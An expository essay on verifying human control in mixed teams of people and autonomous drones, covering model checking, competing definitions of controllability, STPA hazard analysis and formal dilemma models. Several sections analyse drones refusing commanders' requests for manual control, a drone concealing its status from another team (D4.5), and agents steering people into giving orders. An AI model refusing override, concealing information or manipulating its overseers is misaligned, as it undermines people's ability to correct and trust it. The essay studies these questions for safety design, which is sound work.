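# Verifying human control in teams of people and autonomous agents

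## Mixed teams of people and software agents, and what there is to check

A human-agent collective is a team of people and autonomous agents in which either may lead and the lead can change during the task. An agent here is a software program or robot that chooses its own actions. The review article *Human-Agent Collectives* (Jennings, Moreau and colleagues, 2014) introduced the term. It describes a shift from software that waits for instructions to software that acts without waiting, which sometimes puts the person in the supporting role, as in automatic parking and algorithmic trading on stock markets. Because the lead can change while the team works, it is harder to check whether the people keep control.

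Much of the earlier research avoided this problem by either fixing in advance who had authority over whom or keeping the agents in the background as tools. Jennings and colleagues asked instead for flexible autonomy, meaning that an agent sometimes acts on its own and sometimes under close human guidance, depending on circumstances. In their disaster scenario, a group of drones photographs an area with orders not to disturb the rescue workers until the job is complete. If the drones get into difficulty in a tight space beside a building, they request a human's help. They may also interrupt if they find something that justifies it. In either case, a person takes the lead at a moment nobody planned. Control can also shift towards the software. As the rescue effort grows to hundreds of responders and drones, the coordinators may have to leave more of the planning to software, and step back in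 when the software's estimate of how tired people are is wrong.

The teams are also temporary, which the article calls agile teaming. Responders and volunteers register in the morning with whatever they can bring (a drone, a truck, medical supplies). A person or a program proposes a plan, and the others amend it until they agree. Later, when drones run out of power or responders are exhausted, the teams break up and form again with different members. So a check on one fixed set of members covers only part of what happens in a day.

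An autonomous agent can still be under someone's command. *Autonomy Reconsidered*, by Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, includes a definition on which an autonomous robot follows orders, so long as they leave open exactly how to achieve the task. The researchers also observe that most schemes with degrees of autonomy need rules for reassigning the authority to start a task, carry it out and end it. Different members of a team can hold these powers. For example, a commander may have the authority to launch a drone but not, for the next ten seconds, to take over its controls.

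### The drone team

Emergency services commonly divide command into gold, silver and bronze levels, for strategy, tactics and operations on the ground. *A Disaster Response System based on Human-Agent Collectives* (Ramchurn, Huynh and colleagues, 2016) describes a prototype built around the lower two levels. Silver operators at headquarters set goals for several drones at once, such as flying to a point or scanning a region. The drones divided the tasks among themselves by exchanging messages, and the silver operators could overrule any assignment. A bronze operator with a tablet could fly a single drone by hand. In laboratory studies, people who used the allocation software did better than people who planned everything manually, particularly when drones dropped out and somebody had to rebuild the plan quickly. This gain is the practical argument for letting agents lead, although some people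 also relied on the software too much.

*Engineering Responsible And Explainable Models In Human-Agent Collectives* (Abeywickrama and Ramchurn, 2023) presents a formal model of a team of this kind. Two teams search the same disaster area for casualties or resources. One has two drones, two bronze commanders, a silver commander and a planning agent. The other has one of each. An eleventh member, the "environment agent", represents wind, rain, visibility and the level of risk. In a formal model, the word "agent" also covers people, so a commander is represented, like a drone, as a set of states and actions.

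| Member | Job | Powers over the others |
|---|---|---|
| Silver commander | Creates tasks; draws routes or has the planning agent compute them; flags images for bronze to examine | Orders drones to launch, land or stop; edits routes; calls on the planning agent |
| Bronze commander | Watches the video from particular drones and supports mission planning | Changes those drones' routes; asks for manual control, for instance to look closer or drop medical supplies |
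| Planning agent | Estimates travel times and matches drones to targets according to fuel | Allocates routes to drones when silver calls on it |
| Drone | Flies to its target and deals with intruders, altitude and battery on the way | Commands no person, but can turn down some requests from both commanders |

Two people can therefore want different things from one drone. Ramchurn and colleagues describe a bronze operator who disrupts silver's plan by grounding a drone because the weather looks bad to her, or by taking it over to photograph something. Part of their remedy was to mark the drone as "tele-operated" on silver's screen, so that silver at least knows why it has left its route.

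Merritt, Jarabo-Peñas and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems*, argue that the old pattern of one operator per vehicle stops working as fleets grow. The operator has to state an intention for the whole group and still be able to inspect, redirect or take over a single drone when conditions change. Their prototype puts language-model agents between the operator and the drones, and the operator previews and confirms movement requests before the drones act on them.

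### A request at the wrong moment

Suppose a drone is on its way to a target when another aircraft comes close, and the drone breaks off to avoid it. At that moment its bronze commander, who has just seen on the video what may be a person under the rubble, asks for manual control.

In Abeywickrama and Ramchurn's model, the drone rejects the request whenever its battery is too low or it is in its "emergency avoid" state, which covers a detected intruder and a climb above the safe altitude.

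There is a decent case for refusing manual control during an evasive manoeuvre. The other aircraft may not be in the commander's camera picture, and a person who takes over halfway through may not have time to understand what the drone is doing. But this case holds only if the drone's sensors are right. If the intruder was a false reading, or a bird that has already gone, the refusal stops the one team member who might have noticed the mistake from correcting it. People want a manual override in large part because machine judgment can be faulty.

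A stop button doesn't solve this problem. Many machines on the ground are safe once they stand still, but a drone in the air has no such safe state. "Stop" could mean hovering in the path of the other aircraft, landing on whatever is below, or cutting the motors and falling. It is also unclear who should control the button, since silver may want the drone to hold its position while bronze wants to fly it. A check should establish in which situations a request for control takes effect, how long a refusal can last, and what the drone does once the danger has passed. The answers depend on the order of events, and several drones and commanders can produce far too many sequences for a programme of test flights to cover.

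### Model checking with three states

Model checking can, in principle, cover them all. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States, and independently Joseph Sifakis in France, published the field's founding papers in 1981. In their *Turing Lecture* the three describe it as an algorithmic way to determine whether an abstract model satisfies a formal specification. The engineer supplies a finite model, a list of states and the permitted steps between them, together with a requirement in an exact notation. A program then searches every state the model can reach. It either confirms that the requirement holds or returns a counterexample, a run of the model that breaks the requirement, so that the engineer can see the cause of the failure.

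A toy version of the episode above needs only three states.

- **Flying.** The drone heads for its target. Next it may keep flying, start to avoid an intruder, or pass to manual control because the commander has asked.
- **Avoiding.** The drone evades an intruder. Next it may continue to avoid it, or go back to Flying.
- **Manual.** The commander steers. Next the commander may keep control or hand it back, which returns the drone to Flying.

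The drone starts in Flying. One possible requirement is that it never passes directly from Avoiding to Manual. The program checks the two steps that lead out of Avoiding and finds that the requirement holds, because neither step ends in Manual.

The commander also needs the drone, whenever it is in Avoiding, to return eventually to Flying, where a request for control can succeed. The model fails this requirement because nothing in it forces the drone to leave Avoiding. The counterexample is a run in which the drone goes from Flying to Avoiding and stays there forever. The engineer can change the design, for example by limiting how long the drone may avoid before it has to offer control to a person. Alternatively, the engineer can reason that no real intruder stays forever and add that to the model as an assumption, after which the model meets the requirement. Adding the assumption is less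 work, but the result is then reliable only if the assumption is true in practice.

Suppose the engineer had required only that *some* run from Avoiding leads to Manual. The design meets this requirement without any repair, because the drone can go from Avoiding to Flying to Manual. So the same design passes if the requirement is that the commander may get control at some point, and fails if the requirement is that the drone must always come back to where control is available. A reader could not tell from a certificate marked "human control: passed" which requirement the engineer had checked.

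Verification can check an agent's program or its design. *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) describes a checker that runs through all executions of the agent's actual program, so it needs no separate model of the program. This works for agents programmed in a particular style, with explicit beliefs, goals and plans. Abeywickrama and Ramchurn check a design, which is easier to change after a bad result. However, even if the design passes, the software on the drone may not follow it.

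### The right answer to the wrong question

Verification asks whether the design meets the stated requirement. Validation asks whether it is the right requirement, and whether the real team behaves like the model. Model checking does the first of these jobs. (The literature is loose with the words. Abeywickrama and Ramchurn at one point describe the check of their model against its specification as "validation".)

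The toy model shows the difference because it has no step from Manual to Avoiding. It leaves out the case where an intruder appears while the commander is flying the drone, so the program cannot find that case however many times it searches all three states. Every result above is still correct for the model. To find the omission, someone who knows about flying drones has to read the list of steps and ask what happens when a second aircraft appears.

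One can add the missing step to the model, and then the next one, but Fisher and colleagues hold that this process has no end because no model of the real world is exact. They therefore verify the agent's choices rather than the outcomes, proving that the agent never picks an option it believes to be unsafe, given the information it has. For the drone, this would mean proving that it never hands over control while it believes an intruder is near. Other methods, such as simulation and field tests, are needed to check whether the sensors make that belief accurate. This seems a sensible division of labour, although a false alarm could still lock the commander out after a successful proof.

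Requirements need validation too, but the people best placed to judge them usually can't read temporal logic. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) suggests translating verified properties into natural language, so that people without a background in formal methods can compare them with what the system is supposed to do. Its sample property is that the agent will eventually believe it has reached the goal location. A rescue worker reading this in plain English might well notice the word "believe" and ask whether the robot will actually have reached the location.

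The real team may also differ from the model. According to Ramchurn and colleagues, the drones in the 2016 prototype obeyed all instructions, while the drones in the 2023 model can refuse a commander's request. Although the ranks and the scenario are almost the same, a result about who gets control in one of these teams does not carry over to the other. Abeywickrama and Ramchurn leave tests with real users to future work, so their results apply to commanders modelled as states and actions.

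Some researchers have tried to close this gap by combining methods. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026), a paper on robots that help people to dress, describes earlier work on a manufacturing task in which a robot and a person hand objects to each other. The researchers checked the same requirements with model checking, simulation-based testing and physical experiments, so evidence from one method could contradict evidence from another. The paper also notes that one published set of requirement patterns for mobile robots does not explicitly include the human team member. A verifier who started from those patterns could use them correctly without ever checking human control.

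Checking a team like this means answering a series of questions, and the early answers shape the later ones. Which of the competing definitions of human control should the check use? In which situations do a person and an agent both have a claim to decide, and how can one specify those conflicts exactly? How should the model represent the people, the agents and what each can observe, and which requirements should it meet? What does a yes or a failing run from the checker mean, and could a yes mean only that the requirement was met trivially? Does the commander have a plan that relies only on what the commander can see and works whatever the other members do? Could a real commander, tired and short of time, notice the problem and act on it? Do the agents steer the commander into giving the orders they then obey? Does any of this still work when the agents are language models, whose behaviour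 nobody has written down as a short list of states? If the team passes, what can one conclude about its safety, who is responsible when something goes wrong, and how far people should trust it?

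## Deciding what counts as human control

A drone in the disaster team detects that its battery is too low to reach its target or its base. Its bronze commander, who may have seen somebody under the rubble, asks for manual control, and the drone refuses. Whether she has lost control of it depends on the definition of control, and engineers, standards bodies and philosophers use at least five. A verifier has to choose one before writing any requirements, because a design can pass under one definition and fail under another.

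### Steering a system to any state

Control theory, the engineering mathematics behind autopilots and thermostats, has the oldest exact definition. A system is controllable if its inputs can move it from any state to any other in a finite time. For linear systems there is a simple test, which Rudolf Kalman worked out around 1960. Let x be the state, a list of n numbers, and u the inputs. The state changes at the rate

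x′ = Ax + Bu,

where the matrix A describes how the system moves by itself and B describes how the inputs push it. The engineer writes the matrices B, AB, A²B and so on up to Aⁿ⁻¹B side by side. The system is controllable exactly when this combined matrix has rank n, which means that n of its columns are independent of one another.

Suppose a commander broadcasts one speed command to two drones on a straight line. Neither drone moves without a command, so A = 0. Both respond equally, so B = (1, 1). The columns of the combined matrix are (1, 1) and (0, 0), so its rank is 1, but the test requires 2. The drones always move the same distance, so the gap between them never changes and the commander can't choose their positions independently. A separate channel for each drone would let her do so.

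A small difference between the drones is also enough. Suppose each has software that pulls it back towards its starting point at a speed proportional to its distance from there, and the second drone's pull is twice as strong. A now has −1 and −2 on its diagonal, the columns become (1, 1) and (−1, −2), and the rank is 2. In theory, one broadcast command can now bring the drones to any two positions. To get the first drone one metre to the right of its start and the second one metre to the left, the commander could order 18.7 metres per second to the right for 0.69 seconds, then 7.3 metres per second to the left for the same time. The drones would first move about nine and seven metres to the right. They would be in the correct places only for an instant, because no constant command can hold them there.

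Egerstedt (2014), in *Human Interactions With Complex Networks*, notes that some networks may be easy for an algorithm to control but hard for a human operator, and asks how to measure the difference. He imagines a person with a single joystick in the middle of a million robot mosquitoes. The operator needs a simplified representation of the swarm that is controllable, so that manipulating it produces the desired result, and observable, so that it shows the swarm's condition. The operator might steer a few leader robots that the rest follow, or stretch and split a lump of clay that represents the swarm. This suggests that verifiers should apply the test for human control to the controls the operator actually has, rather than to the robots' motors.

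In the 1980s, Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed another version of controllability for discrete changes of mode, such as a switch to manual control. It treats the system as a source of event sequences. The controller can block some events but not others. A requirement is a set of permitted sequences, and it is controllable if no unblockable event can turn a permitted sequence into a forbidden one. In symbols, this condition is KΣᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K, where K is the set of permitted sequences and all their beginnings, Σᵤ is the set of unblockable events, and L is the set of sequences the system can produce.

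The requirement that a drone is never under manual control while its battery is low is not controllable. The drone's software can refuse to grant manual control, but nothing can stop the battery from running low while the commander is already flying, which breaks the requirement. "Never grant manual control once the battery is low" is controllable, because the software only has to withhold the grant. Abeywickrama and Ramchurn use a rule of this weaker kind, about when the commander may enter manual control. A verifier who works with this definition lists the events that nobody can block and looks for requirements that those events can break. Which events the controller can block also depends on who counts as the controller. If it is the commander rather than the software, the controller can't block the drone's refusal.

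### Taking over the controls

*Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines controllability as the property of an AI system that lets a controller intervene in its functioning. This definition is closer to what people usually mean by an override. The system must be able to show the controller its state well enough for the controller to act on it. It must also be able to accept and carry out the controller's instructions, so that its state changes.

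The specification defines a control point as a part of the interface where somebody can apply a control, such as a switch or a subsystem that receives signals. A span of control is the subset of control points that serves one purpose, such as flying the drone by hand. Engagement is when a controller takes over a set of control points, and disengagement is when the controller releases them. Together they make up a transfer of control. The transfer only changes who can give instructions and does not itself steer the drone. A verifier therefore has to test both that the transfer takes place and that instructions work afterwards.

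A transfer of control also takes time, energy and other resources, and can affect the surroundings. Ideally it stays within reasonable limits and causes little interruption to either side. Both the system and the person can be uncertain during the transfer. For a drone with little power left, a ten-second transfer may use up most of what the commander hoped to gain, so checking only that the transfer happens "eventually" would not be enough.

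The two conditions leave some gaps. ISO/IEC recommend that qualified stakeholders be able to observe every state through technical means such as logs and debugging tools. A log that an engineer reads the next morning would meet this recommendation, but it wouldn't help a commander who needs to know immediately why a drone isn't responding, so the verifier has to test what reaches the commander's screen. The controller may also be "another external agent" instead of a human, so a planning program that can redirect every drone could satisfy both conditions even if no person in the team can redirect any. A drone that carries out all its instructions would meet the second condition even if it had steered the commander into giving them. Addressing this problem calls for a causal definition of obedience. ISO/IEC describe controllability as a technical prerequisite of human oversight, a modest claim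 that is probably right.

### Sharing authority for good reasons

*Engineering Responsible And Explainable Models In Human-Agent Collectives* defines controllability as "meaningful control between humans and agents so authority can be shared and assigned", with the aim that the team makes its decisions collectively and responsibly. Under this definition, control is a division of authority within the team, and the drone's share can include the right to refuse a person. Other decisions belong to people. For example, the silver commander makes the final decision on whether a failing drone may crash into the team's own hangar.

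To use this definition, a verifier writes down who has authority in which situation and checks that the model never departs from the list. But nothing checks the list itself. If the list let the drones refuse every request, a design that followed it would pass. Abeywickrama and Ramchurn's rule on manual control, as they describe it, only limits when a drone may grant a request, so a drone that always refused would also satisfy it. The verifier needs a second requirement, that requests succeed whenever the rule allows them, and some account of what makes a division of authority "responsible".

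Philosophers have studied this question under the name "meaningful human control". According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase in a 2013 report on autonomy in British weapons, and it still has no universally accepted definition. The account engineers have developed most is the one Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven published in 2018. It sets two conditions, which Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues explain in *Meaningful human control* (2021). The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to have a proper technical and moral understanding of its behaviour, abilities and possible effects.

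A thermometer tracks temperature because its mercury moves when the temperature changes and stays put when only the humidity does. To test whether a drone tracks a reason in the same way, the verifier changes that reason, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the drone behaves differently. For tracing, the verifier has to find the person with the required understanding, who may be a designer hundreds of miles from the disaster. Neither condition requires that the commander be able to take over at any particular moment, so a system could satisfy both and still lack the override that ISO/IEC's conditions are about.

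Because these two conditions are too abstract to build from easily, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose four more concrete properties. The first is an explicit "moral operational design domain", which extends an idea from the car industry. It describes the conditions in which the system may operate, covering what it ought to do as well as what it can do. For example, a hammer can serve as a weapon, but that use is outside its proper domain. The agent must then stay inside its domain. One way to ensure this is flight envelope protection, which blocks pilot commands that would take an aircraft beyond its operational limits. Refusing a human's command can therefore be part of meaningful human control. But they also think that moral boundaries will always remain blurred, and that people, not agents, should decide when to step outside them. A verifier would check whether the system can reach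 situations outside the domain and whether a person can authorise exceptions.

The second property is that people and agents have compatible representations of the task, the situation and each other's limits. It fails dangerously when a driver believes the car is in control while the car's software has the driver recorded as in control. In the drone team, the verifier can check for such a mismatch by comparing the drone's record of who is flying with what the commander's screen shows.

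The third is that nobody should have authority beyond their ability, or responsibility beyond their authority. A commander who receives manual control two seconds before the battery dies has authority without ability, and it would be unfair to hold her responsible for the crash.

The fourth property is explicit links between the agents' actions and people's decisions. A person who makes a morally significant decision about the system should know at the time that she is responsible for it, and it should be easy to trace any later outcome back to the decisions that led to it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues admit that this may be more demanding than the original tracing condition. To check for these links, a verifier could pick one refused request and try to find out who chose the battery threshold and why.

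A model checker can search for a state outside the domain, provided that somebody has described the domain exactly. It can't show whether the engineer who chose the threshold had thought about people under rubble, so somebody has to ask the engineer.

In later work, Liu and Xu propose dividing authority by risk. An AI system may decide routine matters alone and moderately risky ones under supervision, but in high-risk operations it only supports a human, who makes the final decision. The human's choice must also take effect in practice.

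*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) is about agents that plan and carry out long series of actions. Human oversight, a central safeguard for high-risk systems under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, usually means that someone watches and steps in. There is little point in having an agent if that person must approve every action, but she may notice harm too late if she reviews only the overall pattern. Baum and colleagues therefore add a step before the agent starts, in which the person in charge writes a "normative agenda". This sets out the task's purposes, the limits on what the agent may do, the considerations it should weigh, and the triggers that make it hand a decision back. Afterwards she inspects what happened and revises the agenda.

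Their example is a software secretary that declines meetings for the head of a research group. Each refusal has a decent reason (the slot is taken, the topic is minor), but over a week most of the declined meetings are with students she has a duty to supervise. The agent has followed what the literature calls proximal reasons, which bear on the next action, but missed a distal reason, a standing commitment that comes with her role. Checking each action separately would reveal nothing wrong, so the verifier has to examine whole runs, and also change the agenda to see whether the runs change with it. If no mechanism makes the agent respond to the agenda, Baum and colleagues don't count the arrangement as oversight.

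### Reaching one's goals

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define being in control as being able to set goals one can plausibly attain, and then attaining them reliably. The definition does not mention control over anything. The goals must not be ones that would come about by themselves, so nobody is in control of the sunrise. A person, a company or a whole research community can set the goals, and uses some system to reach them.

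Control requires four things. Whoever is in control has to be able to set goals and replace those that fail. The system needs a working control loop, in which it senses its surroundings, decides, intervenes, and senses again. It also needs enough variety of response to cope with whatever may disturb it. A heating system lacks this variety if it is too weak for a blizzard or measures the temperature only once a year. Only the variety the system will actually use counts, so a powerful heater set never to run at full power may also fail. Lastly, the goals of the parts have to fit the goals of the whole.

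On this view a person can be in control of one goal and not of another, and the test is whether some system is available to her that reliably achieves the goal in question. Chin and colleagues leave "plausible" and "reliable" to the context, so the verifier has to supply the figures. For the drone team, the goal might be to inspect 95% of the flagged sites within ten minutes, in strong wind and with one drone out of action. (A guarantee that holds *whatever* the other members do would be stronger, and is a matter of strategic ability.)

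On this view, a commander is like a delivery company. The company sets routes, deadlines and bonuses, the drivers decide how to drive, and the parcels arrive. Some social theorists would say that the company doesn't control anything, because outsiders can only disturb a social system and never command it. Chin and colleagues answer that this is largely a difference of framing. They say a person controls a system if they understand it well enough to intervene in ways that reliably bring about what they want.

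### One refusal under five definitions

To compare the definitions, suppose the drone has three minutes of power left and its software now rejects all requests for manual control. The bronze commander wants to use one of those minutes to look under a slab.

| Definition | What the verifier tests | Verdict on the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Control theory | Can the commander's inputs bring the drone to any state? | No control: while the refusal lasts, her input moves nothing (B = 0) |
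| ISO/IEC | Does the drone show its state and carry out instructions? | Fails for manual flight if the flight is still feasible; an order to land may still work |
| Abeywickrama and Ramchurn | Does authority lie with the member who should have it in this situation? | Passes: the drone has the right to refuse |
| Meaningful human control | Does the drone respond to the relevant moral reasons, and does someone understand what it does? | Depends on what the threshold takes into account and who chose it |
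| Chin and colleagues | Can the person or team reliably reach the goal? | Depends on whose goal it is and what other drones are available |

ISO/IEC calls a system out of control when it is in an unsafe state and cannot listen for or execute feasible control instructions, and it lists resource limitation among the causes. The word "feasible" is central to this definition. A one-minute look is feasible if the drone has three minutes of power left but not if it has ten seconds, and in the second case a refusal takes away nothing the commander could have used. A model with a single "battery low" state treats these cases as the same. It makes no difference to the commander whether the drone is unable to carry out the instruction or is able to but declines.

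The fixed threshold also does badly on tracking. The drone refuses the request whether the commander is looking at a trapped person or an empty car, and whether it is above a crowd or a field. It responds only to its battery level. It would do better if it granted the request over empty ground, where a fall would hurt nobody. The designers may have known this and chosen a fixed threshold because the drone's sensors can't reliably tell a crowd from a field. That would be a reasonable justification, and tracing requires that someone be able to give it.

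Writers on meaningful human control would also disagree about this drone. The flight envelope example in Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues supports the refusal. Liu and Xu hold that a design that stops human decisions from taking effect undermines the core of meaningful human control. Their example is a diagnostic program that overrules a doctor, which is an imperfect comparison because a disputed diagnosis can often wait a few minutes and an empty battery can't. On the approach of Baum and colleagues, the refusal is acceptable if the person in charge put it in the agenda before the flight, ideally with a trigger for the drone to ask the silver commander when the battery is low and there may be a casualty. This seems the most workable of the three positions, although it only helps if somebody thought of that combination beforehand.

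For Chin and colleagues, the answer depends on the rest of the team. In the larger of Abeywickrama and Ramchurn's two teams, the silver commander may be able to send the second drone to inspect the slab if the first refuses. The smaller team has only one drone, so a refusal means it cannot meet that goal. The same refusal by the same software can therefore leave the larger team in control of its goal but not the smaller one. A verifier who adopts this definition has to repeat the check whenever a drone drops out.

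### When more control is worse

Treating the strictest definition as the safest choice assumes that more control over the agents is always better. The philosopher Sven Nyholm disputed this in 2022. According to Chin and colleagues, he argued that control has several dimensions and is not good in itself. Self-control is usually good, but control over other people can amount to slavery, so some forms of control over AI systems might be bad too. They also report Vacek's (2023) reply that limited yet considerable control over AI is desirable.

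The comparison with slavery has little force for a rescue drone, unless one thinks the drone has interests of its own, but a practical version of the worry has considerable force. Ezio Di Nucci describes a "control paradox", in which more control in one area tends to go with less in another. A manager who dictates every step to a team of specialists may miss the solution they would have found. An operator who flies one drone by hand can lose track of the others. Chin and colleagues trace part of this to a trade-off between variety and alignment. If any bronze commander can take control of any drone at any time, each has more ways to respond to what she sees, but the silver commander's plan is more likely to fail.

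This is a good argument against giving people as many controls as possible, but a much weaker one against letting them take control back. A shepherd can use a dog to move a flock without directing any of the sheep, but only if the dog comes when called. Chin and colleagues' own definition includes the ability to replace goals that have failed, and a commander who has permanently delegated a task can't do that. So the objection allows for a drone that refuses for a stated reason and a limited time, but it doesn't support one that refuses indefinitely and without explanation.

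A usable definition for the drone team would need to name the person, the action, the situations and the time allowed. For example, using made-up figures, the bronze commander might get manual control within two seconds of asking when the drone has more than three minutes of power and is not avoiding an intruder. Below three minutes, the drone would refuse and display the reason, but the silver commander could overrule it. Below thirty seconds, it would land and nobody could stop it. A pilot or a rescue worker could object to any of these numbers more easily than to the word "meaningful".

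## Writing conflicts over control as formal cases

A numerical rule, such as requiring manual control within two seconds of a request, covers only the situations somebody has thought of. To find more of them, safety engineers can use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method that treats accidents as failures of control, whether or not any part breaks. The analyst lists the losses the team wants to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them, draws a diagram of who commands whom and what information comes back, and then checks each command. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) lists four ways a command can lead to a hazard: nobody gives it; somebody gives it; it comes too early, too late or out of order; or it stops too soon or lasts too long. The analyst records each one that applies as an "unsafe control action", along with the circumstances that make it unsafe, since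 engineers would never have included a command that was always unsafe. Finally, the analyst works backwards to possible causes.

Suppose the losses are an injury, a wrecked drone, and a casualty the team fails to find. The table applies the four questions to the bronze commander's command "take manual control".

| The command is | It can do harm when | Rule for the commander |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The drone is dodging an intruder that isn't there, and a casualty lies below | Take control during a false alarm |
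| Given | Another aircraft really is close | Don't take control near another aircraft |
| Mistimed | Too little power remains to look under the slab and then land | Take control while there is power for both |
| Stopped too soon or too late | She lets go close to a wall, or holds on until the drone can't reach a landing place | Hand back in clear air, with enough power to land |

The question about duration applies only to commands that last. Leveson and Thomas's example of a human command, an aircraft crew switching off the brake computer, has no duration, but manual control does. If the designers split manual control into "take" and "release" commands, control that lasts too short or too long a time becomes a release that comes too early or too late.

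Leveson and Thomas want the circumstances to describe the true state of the world, and they leave mistaken beliefs to the search for causes. This separation reveals the conflict over manual control. The rule about false alarms and the rule about real aircraft are consistent, because either there is an aircraft or there isn't. But the drone's sensors and the commander's camera may each show the same thing whether or not one is there, in which case neither side can tell which rule applies.

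The conflicts an analysis finds depend on the losses the analyst starts with. If the list had contained only collisions and wrecked drones, the table would have omitted the false alarm above a casualty. *A risk model and analysis method for the psychological safety* (2024) applies STPA to automated cars and includes the driver's state of mind among the things to protect. In one of its unsafe control actions, the car swerves during a lane change and doesn't respond when the driver asks to take over. Part of the hazard is the driver's rising stress, so the ignored request would count as unsafe even if the car then straightened itself out. Other refusals are acceptable. Leveson and Thomas note that a pilot may disobey air traffic controllers, who have authority over pilots, to keep the flight safe.

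The questions also reveal conflicts in which nobody refuses anything. *Hazard Analysis for Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Johnson, Kopeikin and colleagues, 2021) analyses a system in which software draws up plans for several drones and an operator approves or rejects them. It identifies 130 causal scenarios. In one, the software revises its plan so often that the operator is still assessing one version when the next arrives, so she never approves one in time. In another, a plan becomes urgent after it has reached her, and nothing on the screen alerts her.

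Standard STPA examines one controller's command at a time, but a conflict over control involves at least two. Kopeikin (2024), in *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, extended the method to combinations of commands, looking for gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority. Applying the extension to a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft revealed causes that an earlier analysis of the same system had missed. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, used STPA to catalogue the ways people can lose control of AI systems. They have not yet fully covered systems with several agents or systems where people and AI share the controller's job, and a human-agent collective has both features.

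The method also doesn't guarantee a complete list. Leveson and Thomas say the four types of unsafe command are provably complete, but an analyst still has to imagine the circumstances in which a command would be unsafe. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues apply STPA and two related methods to AI coding agents inside a generic AI company. They expect different analysts to produce different sets of hazards from the same material, and regard this as normal for such methods, whose purpose is to let others inspect the analyst's judgments.

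In the companies' published rules, they found a named role with the authority to expand an AI system's deployment but none with the authority to reduce it. An analyst of the drone team could, with little extra work, check in the same way whether each power has a counterpart. For example, a drone can refuse a request for manual control, so the analyst should ask who can overrule the refusal.

### The drone team's dilemmas

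Abeywickrama and Ramchurn took their conflicts from the rescue scenario rather than from a hazard analysis. They call a decision a dilemma when no choice is clearly preferable, and they describe four main dilemmas, D1 to D4. The first three are ethical and concern what a drone should do when every choice may cause harm.

In D1, a drone loses contact with its server for a prolonged time. It can't just wait, because nobody knows where it is and it endangers others in the air. It can crash into an empty field, if there is one, or into vehicles or infrastructure, another aircraft, animals, or people. In D2, the drone's battery is failing, and the case has two versions. In D2.1, the drone is above a football stadium during a match with a few seconds of power left, and can either fall on the crowd or climb above 500 feet and hit a small passenger aircraft. This is a variant of the trolley problem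 and is similarly artificial, since a real drone with seconds of power left could hardly climb. In D2.2, the drone can still make an emergency landing, but there is no empty field, so it must choose between people, animals and, for example, a road with power lines. In D3, an intruder stays on a collision course despite the drone's evasive action. The drone can hit it head on, hit something on the ground, or break the 500-foot limit and risk meeting other aircraft.

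D4 is about control and comes in five versions.

| Case | Competing claims | Rule in the model |
|---|---|---|
| D4.1 | A bronze commander asks to fly a drone by hand while it is avoiding danger or low on battery | The drone refuses in those states |
| D4.2 | The silver commander asks to change the route of a drone in one of those states | The drone refuses, as in D4.1 |
| D4.3 | The silver commander asks the planning agent for a new plan while a bronze commander is busy flying by hand | The planning agent can turn silver down |
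| D4.4 | A failing drone must crash into the team's hangar or a public car park, and the silver commander may disagree with its choice | The hangar only if silver authorises it; otherwise the car park |
| D4.5 | A drone asks another team's drone for its route and availability, which the second drone could conceal to benefit its own commander | The second drone answers if the first is in flight, and may conceal its status if the first is on the ground |

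Abeywickrama and Ramchurn leave conflicts between two people to future work, but D4.3 looks like one. Silver wants a new plan, bronze wants to keep flying, and the software gives priority to bronze, the lower rank. That may be right, since rerouting a drone while somebody is steering it is dangerous, but the software should at least show silver which of her people is blocking the new plan.

Conflicts between people also occur in practice. Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, observed a Norwegian military course in which trainees managed up to three drones and swapped between two roles, directing the mission and handling the aircraft. Trainees sometimes misjudged whether a message was an order or a suggestion from an equal, especially around the swaps, so tasks started late. This evidence comes from one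 course, but the drone team's commanders could easily make the same mistake.

The rule for D4.5 also has a weakness. Its rationale is that a drone on the ground is not in a critical state of flight, but a drone about to take off has good reason to ask where the others are going. Abeywickrama and Ramchurn add that both of their ethical rules would forbid the lie if D4.5 were treated as an ethical dilemma. Whether a drone may conceal its status therefore depends on how the engineer classifies the case.

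The list is also rather narrow compared with the four questions. It includes a case where a commander asks for control at a bad moment, but none where a commander should take over and doesn't, or keeps control too long.

### A tuple and two rules

An ethical dilemma, in Abeywickrama and Ramchurn's definition, is a tuple (an ordered list of parts) M = (A, C, u, W):

- A is the set of actions open to the drone.
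- C is the set of consequences. Each action a has exactly one, written c(a).
- u gives each consequence a whole number, its utility. Zero or more means no harm, and a negative number means some harm.
- W is the set of options, the actions that the chosen ethical rule permits. Each option is a single action.

The engineer supplies A, C and u, and one of two rules then determines W. Under the utilitarian rule, an action a is permissible if and only if

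u(c(a)) ≥ u(c(b)) for every action b in A.

Under the do-no-harm rule, it is permissible if and only if

u(c(a)) ≥ 0.

In the stadium case, suppose falling on the crowd has an invented utility of −10 and hitting the aircraft has one of −6. The utilitarian rule permits only the climb towards the aircraft, because −6 is higher. The do-no-harm rule permits neither action, because both utilities are negative, so W is empty. This may be an accurate moral verdict, since neither action is harmless, but it leaves the drone without an instruction. Unless the designers have specified what happens when W is empty, the drone will come down wherever its momentum takes it.

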